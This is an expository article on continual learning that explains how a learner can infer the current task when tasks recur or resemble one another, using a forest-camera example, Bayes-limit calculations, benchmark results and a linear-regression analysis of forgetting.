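# Inferring the current task in continual learning when tasks recur or resemble one another

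## Learning a sequence of tasks without being told which one is current

Continual learning, in machine learning, studies models that keep learning while the source of their data changes. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream, where "incrementally" means that new learning should add to the old without overwriting it. Ordinary training avoids this difficulty because the whole dataset is available from the start and shuffled. A continual learner gets the data one part at a time and usually cannot return to earlier parts.

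Suppose a classifier learns to name the animals in pictures from a camera at the edge of a forest, training on the pictures as someone labels them. When it starts in June, the meadow is green and the days are long. By December the same spot is white and mostly dark, and some of the animals have changed colour. The next June, the summer conditions return. Robots face the same problem when they have to recognise a place they visited months earlier. Sünderhauf, Neubert and Protzel (2014), in *Predicting the Change*, describe the difference in appearance between seasons as severe but partly systematic and repeatable. If so, what the classifier learned in its first summer should be useful in its second.

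The *stream* is the ordered sequence of pictures. A *task* is a stretch or set of data with one input distribution and one rule mapping inputs to correct outputs (data-stream researchers call it a "concept"). Summer and winter are two tasks, and summer is a *recurring task* because it appears again after a different task. *Task identity* is the label for the task a picture belongs to, and *task inference* is estimating that label from data when it isn't given.

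Either half of the definition of a task can change. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) calls the change a virtual drift when new kinds of input appear but every earlier input keeps its correct label, and a real drift when the same input now needs a different answer. Snow behind a fox is a virtual drift. A real drift can occur if the camera has to raise an alarm when an animal is out of season. A swallow is normal in July but should set off the alarm in January, and a close-up of the bird may look the same in both months.

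The same stream can be divided into tasks in different ways. The camera's year, for example, could be split into two seasons, twelve months, or days and nights. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue that a stream has no tasks until someone divides it, and they tested whether the choice of division matters. They trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights moved along a fixed path, and divided that path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks while keeping the computing budget constant. Dividing the path into more tasks left the network worse on the parts least like the final task and better on the parts most like it. Since the path was the same each time, some of what papers report as forgetting results from how the stream was divided.

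*Forgetting* on task $i$ is the drop in accuracy $a_{i,i} - a_{i,j}$, where $a_{i,j}$ is accuracy on held-out data from task $i$ after training on a later task $j$. If the camera names 90% of summer animals correctly in September and 60% in March, forgetting is 30 percentage points. Accuracy on summer pictures climbs again during a second summer, so the measurement then depends on the time of year. Forgetting happens because training on winter pictures moves the network's weights away from values that suited summer and toward values that suit winter. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn both if it sees them mixed together.

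Many writers use "catastrophic interference" to mean drastic forgetting. Here, *interference* more broadly means harm to performance on one task that comes from learning another task or applying what was learned from it. If a classifier does worse on a summer picture because it applies what it learned from winter pictures, that is interference, even if it has kept everything it learned from summer pictures.

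It is easy to store what was learned intact by giving each task its own *module*, meaning any stored component tied to that task, whether a separate network, an output layer, or one of the smaller add-ons described below. With a completely separate network for each season, there is no forgetting, but someone or something has to identify the current season to select the right network.

### What the learner knows at test time

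Researchers usually sort continual learning problems into the three scenarios that van de Ven and Tolias (2019) described in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. The scenarios differ in whether the learner receives the task identity at test time and, if it does not, whether it has to infer it. Almost any sequence of tasks can be used in all three. The standard example is Split MNIST, which divides a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). In the table, $X$ stands for the inputs, $C$ for the task identities and $Y$ for the labels within a task. The last two columns give test accuracy for a small network trained on the tasks one after another with no protection against forgetting, and for the same network trained on all the data so far at once.

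| Scenario | Mapping to learn | The camera's question | Split MNIST question | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | $X \times C \to Y$ | It is winter: hare or fox? | These are 2s and 3s: which is it? | 87% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | $X \to Y$ | Season unknown: hare or fox? | Even or odd? | 59% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | $X \to C \times Y$ | Season unknown: which of all the species seen in either season? | Which of the ten digits? | 20% | 97.9% |

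Guessing would score 50% in the first two rows and 10% in the third, so the accuracies are not quite on the same scale, but the drop is still steep. The simplest explanation for the 20% is that after the last task the network answers everything with an 8 or a 9, which make up about a fifth of the test set. Elastic weight consolidation, a popular remedy, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It reached 98.6% in the task-incremental version and 64% in the domain-incremental one, but failed completely in the class-incremental one. Another method, which switches on a different random subset of the network's units for each task, scored 99.1% in the task-incremental version. It could not run in the other two because it needs the task identity to pick the subset. These 2019 results on a toy problem show where the difficulty lies, but not what current systems can do.

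In the domain-incremental case, the learner does not strictly need to know the task, because a fox has the same label in every season. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) use the example of driving in different weather. They note that a learner with task-specific parts must identify the task first, and that this is not necessarily the most efficient way to solve the problem. One shared model might do better. In the class-incremental case, the learner must infer the task, because the task determines which labels are possible. This inference is often implicit, since a network can map each picture directly to one of all the labels it has learned, and that label identifies the task.

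One can also split the class-incremental problem explicitly into two steps, first identifying the task and then the class within it. The first step is usually harder. It resembles *out-of-distribution detection*, which means deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the one a model was trained on. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that if a learner stores a module per task and trains a selector to choose among them, the selector must distinguish categories that never appear together in training, which is itself a class-incremental problem. The selector may therefore be prone to forgetting even if the modules are protected from it.

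### When a task comes back

Few standard benchmarks bring back an earlier task, as the camera's second summer does. The reason seems to be mostly convenience. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, recount how computer vision researchers first made streams by chaining existing datasets together, one per task, and later by splitting a single dataset by class, which works with any labelled dataset. Splitting by class imposes what they call the "no repetition" constraint: if $C_i$ is the set of classes in step $i$ of the stream, then $C_i \cap C_j = \emptyset$ for all $i \neq j$, so no class returns after its step. They object that robots, self-driving cars and financial forecasters meet old patterns all the time, and that the constraint makes forgetting look like a bigger share of the problem than it is.

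The three scenarios do not require this. Their general form in *Three types of incremental learning* separates the set of tasks from the schedule on which they appear. Observation $i$ in step $t$ of the stream is a draw from a mixture,

$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c \in C} p_c^{t,i}\, D_c,$$

where $D_c$ is the data distribution of task $c$ and $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability that this observation comes from it. In the usual benchmark each task has probability one during a single step and zero otherwise. For the camera, the probability of summer falls through the autumn and rises again in spring, with some weeks in which either season might supply the next picture.

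*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that deliberately repeated classes in its data streams. The stream generator lets users set the probability that a class reappears after its introduction. A probability of zero produces the standard benchmark, and a probability of one keeps every class in the stream permanently. The competition streams had 50 steps of 2,000 images each. Classes returned in changing combinations, so individual classes recurred but whole tasks did not, unlike when a season returns. *NeuMoSync* (2026), which presents a new learning method, still describes repetition as rarely addressed in the field. It tests the method on a purpose-built stream in which one task returns every three tasks and the rest never return.

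When tasks never recur, a learner that detects a change in the data can assume the task is new and start a new module. When tasks can recur, the learner must also determine whether the task is new or one of the $k$ it has stored, which gives $k+1$ possible answers. For example, a learner that has seen a summer and then a winter must determine, when the snow melts, whether summer has returned or a third condition has begun. If it recognises summer, it can start from what it learned last summer. Methods from the data-stream tradition mostly don't do this and instead relearn the returning task from scratch, as Cossu and colleagues describe.

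### Choosing what to train and choosing what to use

The camera's classifier has to infer the season both during training and at test time. During training, it receives labelled pictures and either chooses a module to update or creates a new one. At test time, it receives an unlabelled picture and chooses which stored module should classify it.

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) classifies these problems with two letters, the first for training and the second for test time. G means the task identity is given, and N means it is not. In GG problems there is nothing to infer. In GN problems the learner is told the task during training but must infer it at test time. In NN problems it is never told. The paper's method uses one network with fixed random weights and stores a mask for each task that switches off some of the connections. In GN problems it infers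 which mask fits a test input. In NN problems it also does this during training, and adds a new mask when no stored mask fits clearly better than the others.

Class-incremental benchmarks are usually GN problems, where task identity is given during training but not at test time, because the arrival of new labels shows that a new task has begun. The three scenarios classify problems only by what the learner knows at test time, and van de Ven and colleagues supplied the task identity during training in all their comparisons. A high score under those conditions is no evidence that a method could recognise a recurring task during training.

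An *assignment error* occurs during training, when the learner trains the wrong module on incoming data or opens a new one unnecessarily. If the first snowy pictures of November go into the summer module, that module drifts towards winter, and the damage remains after the snow has gone. If the second summer looks unfamiliar enough that the learner opens a third module, nothing is overwritten, but what was learned about summer is split between two modules, each with half the training data. The learner also has one more module to confuse with the others at test time.

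A *retrieval error* occurs at test time, when the learner uses the wrong module or memory to answer an input. For example, a picture of a pale, foggy meadow in July might go to the winter module, which misidentifies the roe deer in it. The error affects only that picture, unless the learner trains on its own answers. The learner also has different evidence at test time. In training it has labels and often a whole batch of pictures from the same week, but at test time it may have only a single unlabeled picture.

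*MOS* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides forgetting in a similar but not identical way. Retrieval-level forgetting is the harm caused by retrieval errors. Parameter-level forgetting is the drift of stored components through repeated updates. This drift can happen even when every assignment is correct, for instance when two tasks share a component and both keep training it.

### Frozen models, replay and the task oracle

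Much of the recent work starts from a large model that has already trained on a vast general dataset, and freezes its weights. For each new task it then trains only a small add-on. A *prompt*, in this setting, is a short set of learned vectors that joins the input or the attention layers of the frozen model. An *adapter* is a small set of trainable weights added to the model. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, it sits beside a layer and adds a correction to that layer's output:

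$$x_{\text{out}} = \text{MLP}(x_{\text{in}}) + \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{in}} W_{\text{down}})\, W_{\text{up}}.$$

Here MLP is the frozen layer, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the two $W$ matrices are the only adapter weights that train. They reduce the signal to fewer dimensions and then expand it again. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a similar method that adds a small update to existing weight matrices. Because these additions are small, a learner can keep one per task, and choosing among them becomes the weak point. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) says that retrieving prompts without task identities is error-prone and that mismatched prompts worsen predictions on old classes.

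In *replay*, the learner keeps some earlier examples in a buffer and mixes them into later training, minimising the sum of the errors on current and replayed data. In December, every batch of the camera's training data would still include a few June pictures. With replay, the learner controls which examples it sees again and when. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the environment, not the learner, controls repetition, where tasks themselves return. Replay can also protect the selector. In *CARL-CXR*, Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) adapted a frozen image model to chest X-rays from two large datasets in turn, training one adapter for each and a small selector network to choose between them. The adapters stay fixed once trained, but the selector updates with every new dataset and can forget. They therefore store internal features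 from earlier X-rays and replay those to the selector, which avoids keeping the patients' images.

To measure how much performance drops when a learner must infer the task, researchers compare its score with the score it gets from a *task oracle*, an experimental condition in which they supply the true task identity. They also measure the *matching rate*, the share of test inputs for which the learner selects the module trained on that input's task. Kavitha and colleagues report both for a classifier of X-rays whose modules are adapters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scores 0.74 with the oracle and 0.75 without it. But the second score covers only the X-rays that reached the right adapter, as they acknowledge, so it leaves out every case where inference failed. A fair test would score every X-ray with the adapter the learner selected, right or wrong. The matching rate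 is about 65% on each dataset, where chance would give 50%. They also report an overall rate of 75%, but their own counts (3,383 of 5,159 images and 432 of 668) give 65.5%.

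## Why recurring and similar tasks are hard to tell apart

A matching rate of 65% could mean that the selector is poor. It could also mean that the X-rays in the two datasets look so alike that no selector could do much better. To know which, one has to know how well the best possible selector would do, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. For an input $x$ and a task $c$,

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c).$$

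The likelihood, $p(x \mid c)$, measures how common inputs like $x$ are in task $c$. The prior, $p(c)$, is the probability of task $c$ before the learner sees $x$. Their product, rescaled so that it sums to one over all tasks, is the probability that $x$ came from $c$.

Suppose the forest camera takes a picture of a pale meadow in fog, and such pictures are four times as common in winter as in summer. If both seasons were equally likely beforehand, the picture raises the probability of winter to 80%. If the camera has a clock and it is July, the prior odds on winter might be 1 to 99, and the same picture raises the probability of winter only to 4%. Regular patterns in the stream can also supply a prior. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, mention road traffic, which varies with the hour and the date, and a robot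 exploring a building. Once the robot has seen every room, the prior probability of a new room is zero, and the robot only has to choose among the rooms it knows.

A learner that always picks the most probable task makes as few errors as any learner could with the same information. When two tasks, A and B, are equally likely, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} D, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2} \int \left| p(x \mid A) - p(x \mid B) \right| dx.$$

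$D$ is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is 1 when they do not overlap and 0 when they are identical. A bigger network or longer training can bring a selector closer to this limit but not past it, because the limit comes from the data.

Real learners do worse than the limit because they have to estimate the distributions. Xing and Yau (2025), in *Continual learning via probabilistic exchangeable sequence modelling*, built a learner that estimates them explicitly. An invertible network, conditioned on the task and the label, converts each input into a Gaussian variable, so the learner can calculate how probable an input is under every task it has met. When a new task arrives, the learner also trains on generated examples of the old tasks to keep its old estimates from drifting.

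### Two overlapping Gaussians

Let each input be a single number, such as the average brightness of a picture. In task A, the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In task B, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is the same. If the tasks are equally likely, the best rule is to answer B whenever $x$ is above ½. This rule is right 69.1% of the time. In general, for two such Gaussians,

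$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi(d'/2),$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, also use the relation in reverse. They take the best possible accuracy for two Gaussians of any shape, convert it into an equivalent $d'$, and apply the method to questions such as how well an observer could detect camouflage.

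Some inputs are more informative than others. The log odds in favour of B are $x - ½$, so an input of 2 makes B 82% probable, while an input of exactly ½ does not change B's probability.

If $n$ independent inputs are known to come from the same task, their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the tasks are $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart. With four inputs, the learner identifies the task correctly 84.1% of the time, and with sixteen, 97.7% of the time. With 64, it makes about one error in 30,000. A learner with a whole batch from one task therefore has a large advantage, and some trained networks infer a single task for the whole batch.

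Evidence from independent features of a single input adds up in the same way. If two tasks differ by one standard deviation in each of sixteen such features, one picture is enough to identify the task with 97.7% accuracy. Photographs have thousands of pixels, so summer and winter are usually easy to tell apart. Tasks are hard to tell apart when they differ in few features, or only slightly.

However, this calculation overstates how much batches help. Sixteen frames of the same fox, taken a second apart, contain little more information than one. If every two inputs from a task have a correlation of 0.5, sixteen inputs identify the task only 75% of the time, and no number of them can do better than 76%. Xing and Yau's model partly accounts for this by treating inputs within a task as correlated. The inputs must also all come from the same task. If eight come from A and eight from B, their average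 will be close to ½, which is no evidence for either.

Adding tasks lowers the maximum accuracy further. With ten equally likely tasks whose means are spaced one standard deviation apart along a line, the best rule identifies the right task from a single input only 44% of the time.

### When the inputs are identical

If the two Gaussians have the same mean, $d'$ is zero however many inputs the learner collects. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) proves the general version for two environments with the same distribution of images but different labelling rules. Any sequence of unlabelled images is equally probable in both environments, so any test of those images is just as likely to give a particular answer in either one. If the two environments are equally likely beforehand, the learner picks the wrong rule half the time.

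In the copy task, a standard exercise for recurrent networks (which read a sequence one step at a time), the network reads a random pattern of bits, then a stop signal, and has to reproduce the pattern from memory. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ehret, Henning and colleagues, 2020) used a permuted version in which each task has its own order for outputting the steps. The input is random bits in every task, so it doesn't show which order to use. Wherever two orders put different bits in the same position, using the wrong order is no better than guessing.

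Ehret and colleagues therefore supplied the task identity in training and at test time. They note that a separate system could infer it from suitable context, but this context has to come from outside the pattern. Knowing the task did not always lead to a high score. An online variant of elastic weight consolidation scored 98.7% when each task had its own output layer. When the tasks shared one output layer and the network received the task identity as an extra input, the score fell to 68.4%. A method that generates separate weights for each task scored 95.8% under the same conditions.

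### How much confusion costs

Whether confusing two tasks matters to a learner depends on the tasks' rules as well as their inputs. Suppose two forest wardens take turns on duty. One wants an alarm for foxes and the other for deer, but the pictures are the same whoever is on duty. The table compares this example with three others.

| Inputs and rules | Camera example | What could separate the tasks | Cost of confusing them |
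|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, same rule | Last summer and an identical summer this year | Only the date | None |
| Same inputs, conflicting rules | The two wardens' alarms | Labels, rewards, or the duty roster | A wrong answer wherever the rules disagree |
| Similar inputs, compatible rules | Naming animals in June and in July | A large batch of pictures | Usually small |
| Different inputs, same rule | Naming a fox on grass and on snow | Often a single picture | High if a module copes badly with unfamiliar pictures |

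When summer returns unchanged, the learner should not create a second summer module. If it does, it can only guess which of the two is the "right" one for a summer picture, although this hardly matters if both have learned the rule.

Ehret and colleagues tested true recurrence by presenting the same five permuted copy tasks twice, under ten different task identities. With elastic weight consolidation, the network reused its earlier internal representations when the tasks came back. The method that generates weights mostly did not, and only two of the five returning tasks ended up with settings that resembled their first ones. Both methods still scored about 99%, so missing the recurrence did not visibly harm accuracy. But the problem was small, and each task had plenty of training data. A learner with little data would gain more from recognising a task. Ehret and colleagues also warn that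 two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute much the same thing.

Matching inputs do not prove that a task has returned, because the rule for answering them may have changed. This summer's pictures could match last summer's perfectly even if someone changed the alarm rule in between. A learner that compares new data with a stored statistical summary of each task's inputs can at best establish that the inputs have returned. It needs evidence about correct answers to tell whether the rule has returned too.

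#### Conflicting rules

Researchers can create a conflict between rules by relabelling a dataset. In Random Label MNIST, one of the benchmarks in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), the digit images stay the same but get new labels in every task. The model receives no signal when the task changes. The benchmark mainly tests whether a network can keep learning, rather than whether it can work out which set of labels applies.

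Cossu and colleagues compared a stream of tasks with conflicting rules to one in which only the inputs changed. In the conflicting stream, a small network saw all ten digits throughout but had to answer five yes-or-no questions in turn: whether the digit was even, above 4, a multiple of three, prime (counting 1), and between 2 and 5. For a 7, the correct answers are no, yes, no, yes and no, and nothing in the image shows which question is current. In the other stream, the question was always whether the digit was odd or even, and the digits changed two at a time. The scores below are Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged over all the tasks seen so far. The "change" columns show how much the score on a task changed after training on later ones.

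| Method | New digits, same question: score | Change | Same digits, new question: score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| Replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.85 |

Replay barely helped when the question changed, although it nearly solved the problem when the question stayed the same. Replayed images are labeled with the answers to old questions, so the network trains on contradictory answers to the same image. Cossu and colleagues found that this also made it slower to learn the current question. The low scores do not show how much the network forgot, because even a network that remembered all five rules perfectly would have had to guess which one to apply.

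The learner needs a label, a reward or a statement of the rule to resolve such a conflict. Lamaakal and colleagues give their system a written description of the revised categories and a few images labelled under the new rule, and they argue that it needs both. The description can indicate that one category has become two without specifying where the boundary between them runs in actual images. A few images show part of that boundary but little of what the new categories mean.

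The number of labels needed to tell two rules apart depends on how often they disagree. If they give different answers for a fraction $q$ of inputs, the probability that $m$ random labelled examples show no difference between them is $(1-q)^m$. One label is enough if the rules always disagree. If they disagree on 5% of pictures, the learner needs 59 labels for a 95% chance of seeing a difference. But using the wrong rule then gives wrong answers for only 5% of pictures, so the conflicts that are hardest to notice tend to be the least harmful, unless the rare cases are the important ones.

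Lesort and colleagues go further and say that a fully unsupervised learner cannot identify the task or a change of task. This is true when only the rule changes, but taken literally the claim is too strong. A learner can notice snow without labels, and they themselves write that abrupt changes might be detectable automatically.

After detecting a conflict, the learner must either discard the old rule or keep it alongside the new one. Lesort and colleagues describe both possibilities. Sometimes the new labels are correct and the learner should forget the old ones, as when doctors revise the names of diseases and the old names are usually obsolete. In other cases both are worth remembering, as when a user's mood changes what they want from a recommender system and the old preferences may return. The data can look the same in both situations when the change happens. If the learner overwrites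 a rule it will need again, the mistake will only become apparent when the old task returns.

#### Compatible rules

When two tasks share a set of labels, the learner does not have to commit itself to one of them. It can weight each task's answer by the probability of the task:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

If the correct answer to a picture is the same in June and July, the learner's answer doesn't depend on how it divides the probability between the two months. Even a learner that picks only one module makes few extra errors if the two tasks rarely disagree. In the Gaussian example, the learner assigns 31% of single inputs to the wrong task. If the two rules disagree on only 2% of those inputs, these mistakes add wrong answers on about 0.6% of all inputs.

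An ideal learner's mistakes should also do little harm, because the inputs it confuses are common in both tasks. Both modules have therefore probably trained on something similar. A badly trained selector lacks this protection, since it can send a picture to a module that was never trained on anything like it.

This is the danger when the inputs differ but the rule is the same, as with a fox on grass and a fox on snow. Van de Ven and Tolias call this the domain-incremental scenario. A single picture usually shows the season, though an ideal shared model would not need to know it. But a module trained only on summer pictures has learned the rule only for summer pictures. The odd-or-even stream gives a rough idea of how large the loss could be. After training on the latest two digits, the unprotected network scored 0.77 lower on earlier digits than when it first learned them, although the task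 was still to tell odd from even. A separate module trained only on the latest pair would probably do no better on the other digits.

### What counts as the same task

Someone has to decide whether this summer and last summer are the same task. Korte and colleagues define a task as all the segments of a stream that carry the same label. The label may come from a person, or from a rule such as grouping segments whose measured difference is below a threshold. If last summer was cool and wet and this one is hot and dry, a strict threshold makes this summer a new task, while a loose one makes it a return of last summer's task. Korte and colleagues argue that no level of detail is the single correct one, and that locomotion, running and extending a leg are all defensible names for the same behaviour.

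A threshold can also give inconsistent answers. Each month from January to July may be close enough to the next to count as the same task, even though January and July are far apart.

The position of the boundaries matters as much as the threshold, because a small shift can change which tasks appear to recur. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a stream that follows a regular cycle, $\sin(\omega t)$, plus noise. Suppose the temperature at the camera follows such a cycle, peaking at midsummer. Boundaries at the equinoxes divide the year into a warm half and a cold half, which alternate as two tasks. Their average temperatures are 0.64 and −0.64, on a scale where the midsummer peak is 1 and the midwinter low is −1. Boundaries at the solstices divide the same temperatures into two halves with identical distributions,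 each averaging 0, so a single task appears to repeat every six months.

Filat and colleagues then tested how much the choice of boundaries affects the evaluation of real methods. Their stream was 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech university internet provider. A forecasting model predicted the average duration of traffic at 100 addresses, ten minutes ahead. They cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and kept the model and training budget the same. All three lengths are two days longer than a whole number of weeks, so that the weekdays line up the same way. Forgetting here is how far the error on a task has risen above its lowest earlier value, and both measures are multiplied by 1,000.

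| Method | Error: 9 days | 30 days | 44 days | Forgetting: 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

Learning without Forgetting trains a model to keep reproducing its own earlier outputs. With 44-day tasks, the unprotected model forgets a good deal, and two of the methods prevent this entirely. The 9-day or 30-day results alone would suggest that this stream causes almost no forgetting and that protection is pointless. Part of the increase in error may be an artefact, because Filat and colleagues scaled each task's values by the largest value in its training data, so moving the task boundaries also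 changed the scale of the errors. They also used only one dataset.

A separate test measured how fragile each division was by moving every boundary at random by up to a day and recording how much the pattern of differences between tasks changed. The average change was 0.12 for the 9-day tasks, 0.08 for the 30-day tasks and 0.06 for the 44-day tasks. A robust division is not necessarily easy, since the 44-day tasks were the least sensitive to these shifts but had by far the highest errors.

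Korte and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment, in which a student network imitates a teacher whose weights slowly change. The versions of the teacher follow conflicting rules, but the inputs always come from the same Gaussian distribution, so the student can never tell from an input which version to imitate. The student had 10,000 training examples in total, which meant 2,000 per task when there were five tasks and 200 when there were fifty.

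Korte and colleagues varied the order and similarity of the tasks as well as their number. Reversing the order of the fifty tasks also reversed the pattern of what the student retained, and after shuffling, a task's place on the path no longer predicted how well the student retained it. Making the teacher travel further, so that the tasks became less alike, raised the student's final error on all of them. Changing only the teacher's output weights caused more forgetting than changing only its earlier layers.

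The student had one set of weights and no protection against forgetting, so the results do not show how a learner with separate modules would respond. The number of tasks also affected the training data as well as the measurement, since the student saw five fixed versions of the teacher with five tasks and fifty with fifty. Korte and colleagues predict that if a learner does not use the task boundaries, moving them will not change its errors but will change the forgetting that researchers report. They also cite work by Jhajj and Lin on a knowledge graph, a large network of linked facts, in which grouping the facts by type of relation produced about 9.8 percentage points more forgetting than grouping them at random.

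The matching rate also depends on the task boundaries, because they determine which module counts as correct. If an evaluator splits a month of uniform data into two equal tasks, no selector can have an expected matching rate above 50% on them, even if every answer is right. A low matching rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy.

For some streams, any list of tasks may be artificial. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling boxes whose weight is distributed unevenly. The right action depends on the centre of mass, which can be anywhere in the box, so there are no separate tasks to discover. Bayes' rule still applies if $c$ stands for the position of the centre of mass instead of the name of a task. The robot then estimates that position, and a small error in the estimate will usually cause only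 a small error in the movement.

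## What one shared model does with similar and repeated tasks

A learner can also do without task identities. In the simplest version, all data updates the same network's weights as it arrives, and every test input goes through that network. The forest camera would have one classifier that trains on snow in January, on grass in July and on snow again the next January. The shared part can also be smaller than a network, such as a single prompt that every task trains, or it can be a recurrent network that retains some information about recent inputs.

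A learner with only one module cannot choose the wrong one, so it makes no assignment or retrieval errors, and the only remaining problem is that its weights drift. Plain training of a shared network, often called naive fine-tuning, is therefore a useful baseline. If it does as well as a system that infers the task, the inference adds nothing.

The baseline can succeed only if a single rule gives the right answer to every input from every task. Naming animals meets this condition, but no shared model can handle the two wardens' alarms unless its input indicates who is on duty. Even when a single rule exists, a network that sees the tasks in turn may not find it. For linear models, we can work out exactly whether it will.

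### Two linear tasks

Suppose each season has one picture, described by a list of features $x$ scaled to length 1. The model predicts a number, such as the animal's height, by computing $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is its list of weights. The summer picture is $x_1$ with correct answer $y_1$, the winter picture is $x_2$ with correct answer $y_2$, and the angle between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $\theta$. A small angle means the two pictures have similar features. Assume at least one set of weights answers both correctly, and let $w^*$ be the one nearest to the starting weights.

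Let $e = w - w^*$ be the remaining error in the weights. The squared error on a task is $(x \cdot e)^2$. Its gradient points along $x$, so training moves the weights only in that direction and stops when $x \cdot e = 0$. Training on a task therefore removes the part of $e$ that lies along that task's input and does not change the rest.

After the first summer, $e$ is perpendicular to $x_1$. Call its length $r$. Winter then removes the part along $x_2$. The line perpendicular to $x_2$ is at an angle $\theta$ to the line perpendicular to $x_1$, so the remaining error has length $r\cos\theta$. It is at an angle of $90° - \theta$ to $x_1$, so its part along $x_1$ has length $r\cos\theta\sin\theta$. The squared error on the summer task, which was zero before winter began, is now

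$$L_1 = r^2\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta = \tfrac{r^2}{4}\sin^2 2\theta.$$

At 0° the two inputs are identical, so training on winter doesn't disturb what the model learned from summer. At 90° training on winter changes only weights that the summer prediction doesn't depend on. The error is largest at 45°, where it is $r^2/4$.

When summer returns, training again removes the part of $e$ along $x_1$, and its length shrinks by another factor of $\cos\theta$. The same happens at every later change of season. After $k$ seasons, the squared error on the season that has just been absent is

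$$r^2\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta.$$

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) proved a general version for tasks with many examples, in which the worst of several angles replaces $\theta$. The table shows the squared error on summer at the end of each winter, in units of $r^2$.

| Angle between the inputs | After 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 10 cycles |
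|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | 0.00003 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

Similar tasks interfere little with each other, but the model also learns little from alternating between them. After one cycle, the tasks at 45° cause nearly nine times as much forgetting as the tasks at 10°, but by the third cycle they cause less. At 10°, each change of season removes only 1.5% of the error in the weights, so after two full cycles the weights are still 96% as far from $w^*$ as they were after the first summer, compared with 35% at 45°. Forgetting takes about 38 more cycles to fall to a tenth of its first value at 10°, but only two more at 45°.

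#### When the two tasks disagree

These results require a single set of weights $w^*$ that solves every task. No such weights exist when tasks have identical inputs but different answers, as with the two wardens. The formula would give zero forgetting at $\theta = 0$, but it does not apply here. Each time the model fits the second warden's labels, its squared error on the first warden's task becomes $(y_1 - y_2)^2$, no matter how many times the cycle repeats.

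Tasks that nearly conflict behave almost as badly, even though a common solution exists. Suppose the model has finished summer and its first prediction for winter is wrong by $\delta$. That error is the part of $e$ along $x_2$, so $\delta = r\sin\theta$, and the forgetting after winter is

$$L_1 = \delta^2\cos^2\theta.$$

At 10°, 97% of the squared error that training has just removed from winter reappears in summer. After two cycles the figure is still 91% of the original $\delta^2$. At 80° it is 3% after the first cycle. The error no longer peaks at 45° and is now largest for the most similar inputs. Both formulas describe the same model, but the first compares angles at a fixed distance to the common solution, and the second compares them at a fixed disagreement. If two inputs are almost identical and their answers clearly differ, the common solution must be very far away, because only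 huge weights can turn a tiny difference in features into a large difference in output.

Two extra input features can give the linear model the task's identity. One equals 1 when the first warden is on duty, and the other equals 1 when the second is. The same picture under the two wardens then gives two inputs at an angle of 60°. A common solution exists, each change of warden halves the error in the weights, and forgetting falls by a factor of 16 per cycle. One shared model is then enough, but the learner has to infer the two features if nobody supplies them.

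### Similarity in trained networks

Experiments with neural networks have also found that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that similar tasks caused less forgetting than dissimilar ones in one setting and more in another. It proposes that this happens because forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, and because how similar two tasks are for a network depends on the training as well as on the raw images. Comparing high with intermediate similarity will therefore suggest that similarity reduces forgetting, while comparing low with intermediate similarity will suggest that it increases forgetting.

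Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) found the same peak when a small student network learned to imitate two teacher networks in turn. Evron and colleagues point out that similarity in that study meant how alike the teachers were, not the angle between inputs. The match with the 45° result is therefore encouraging but loose. The student also had a separate output layer for each task, so someone had to specify which one to use.

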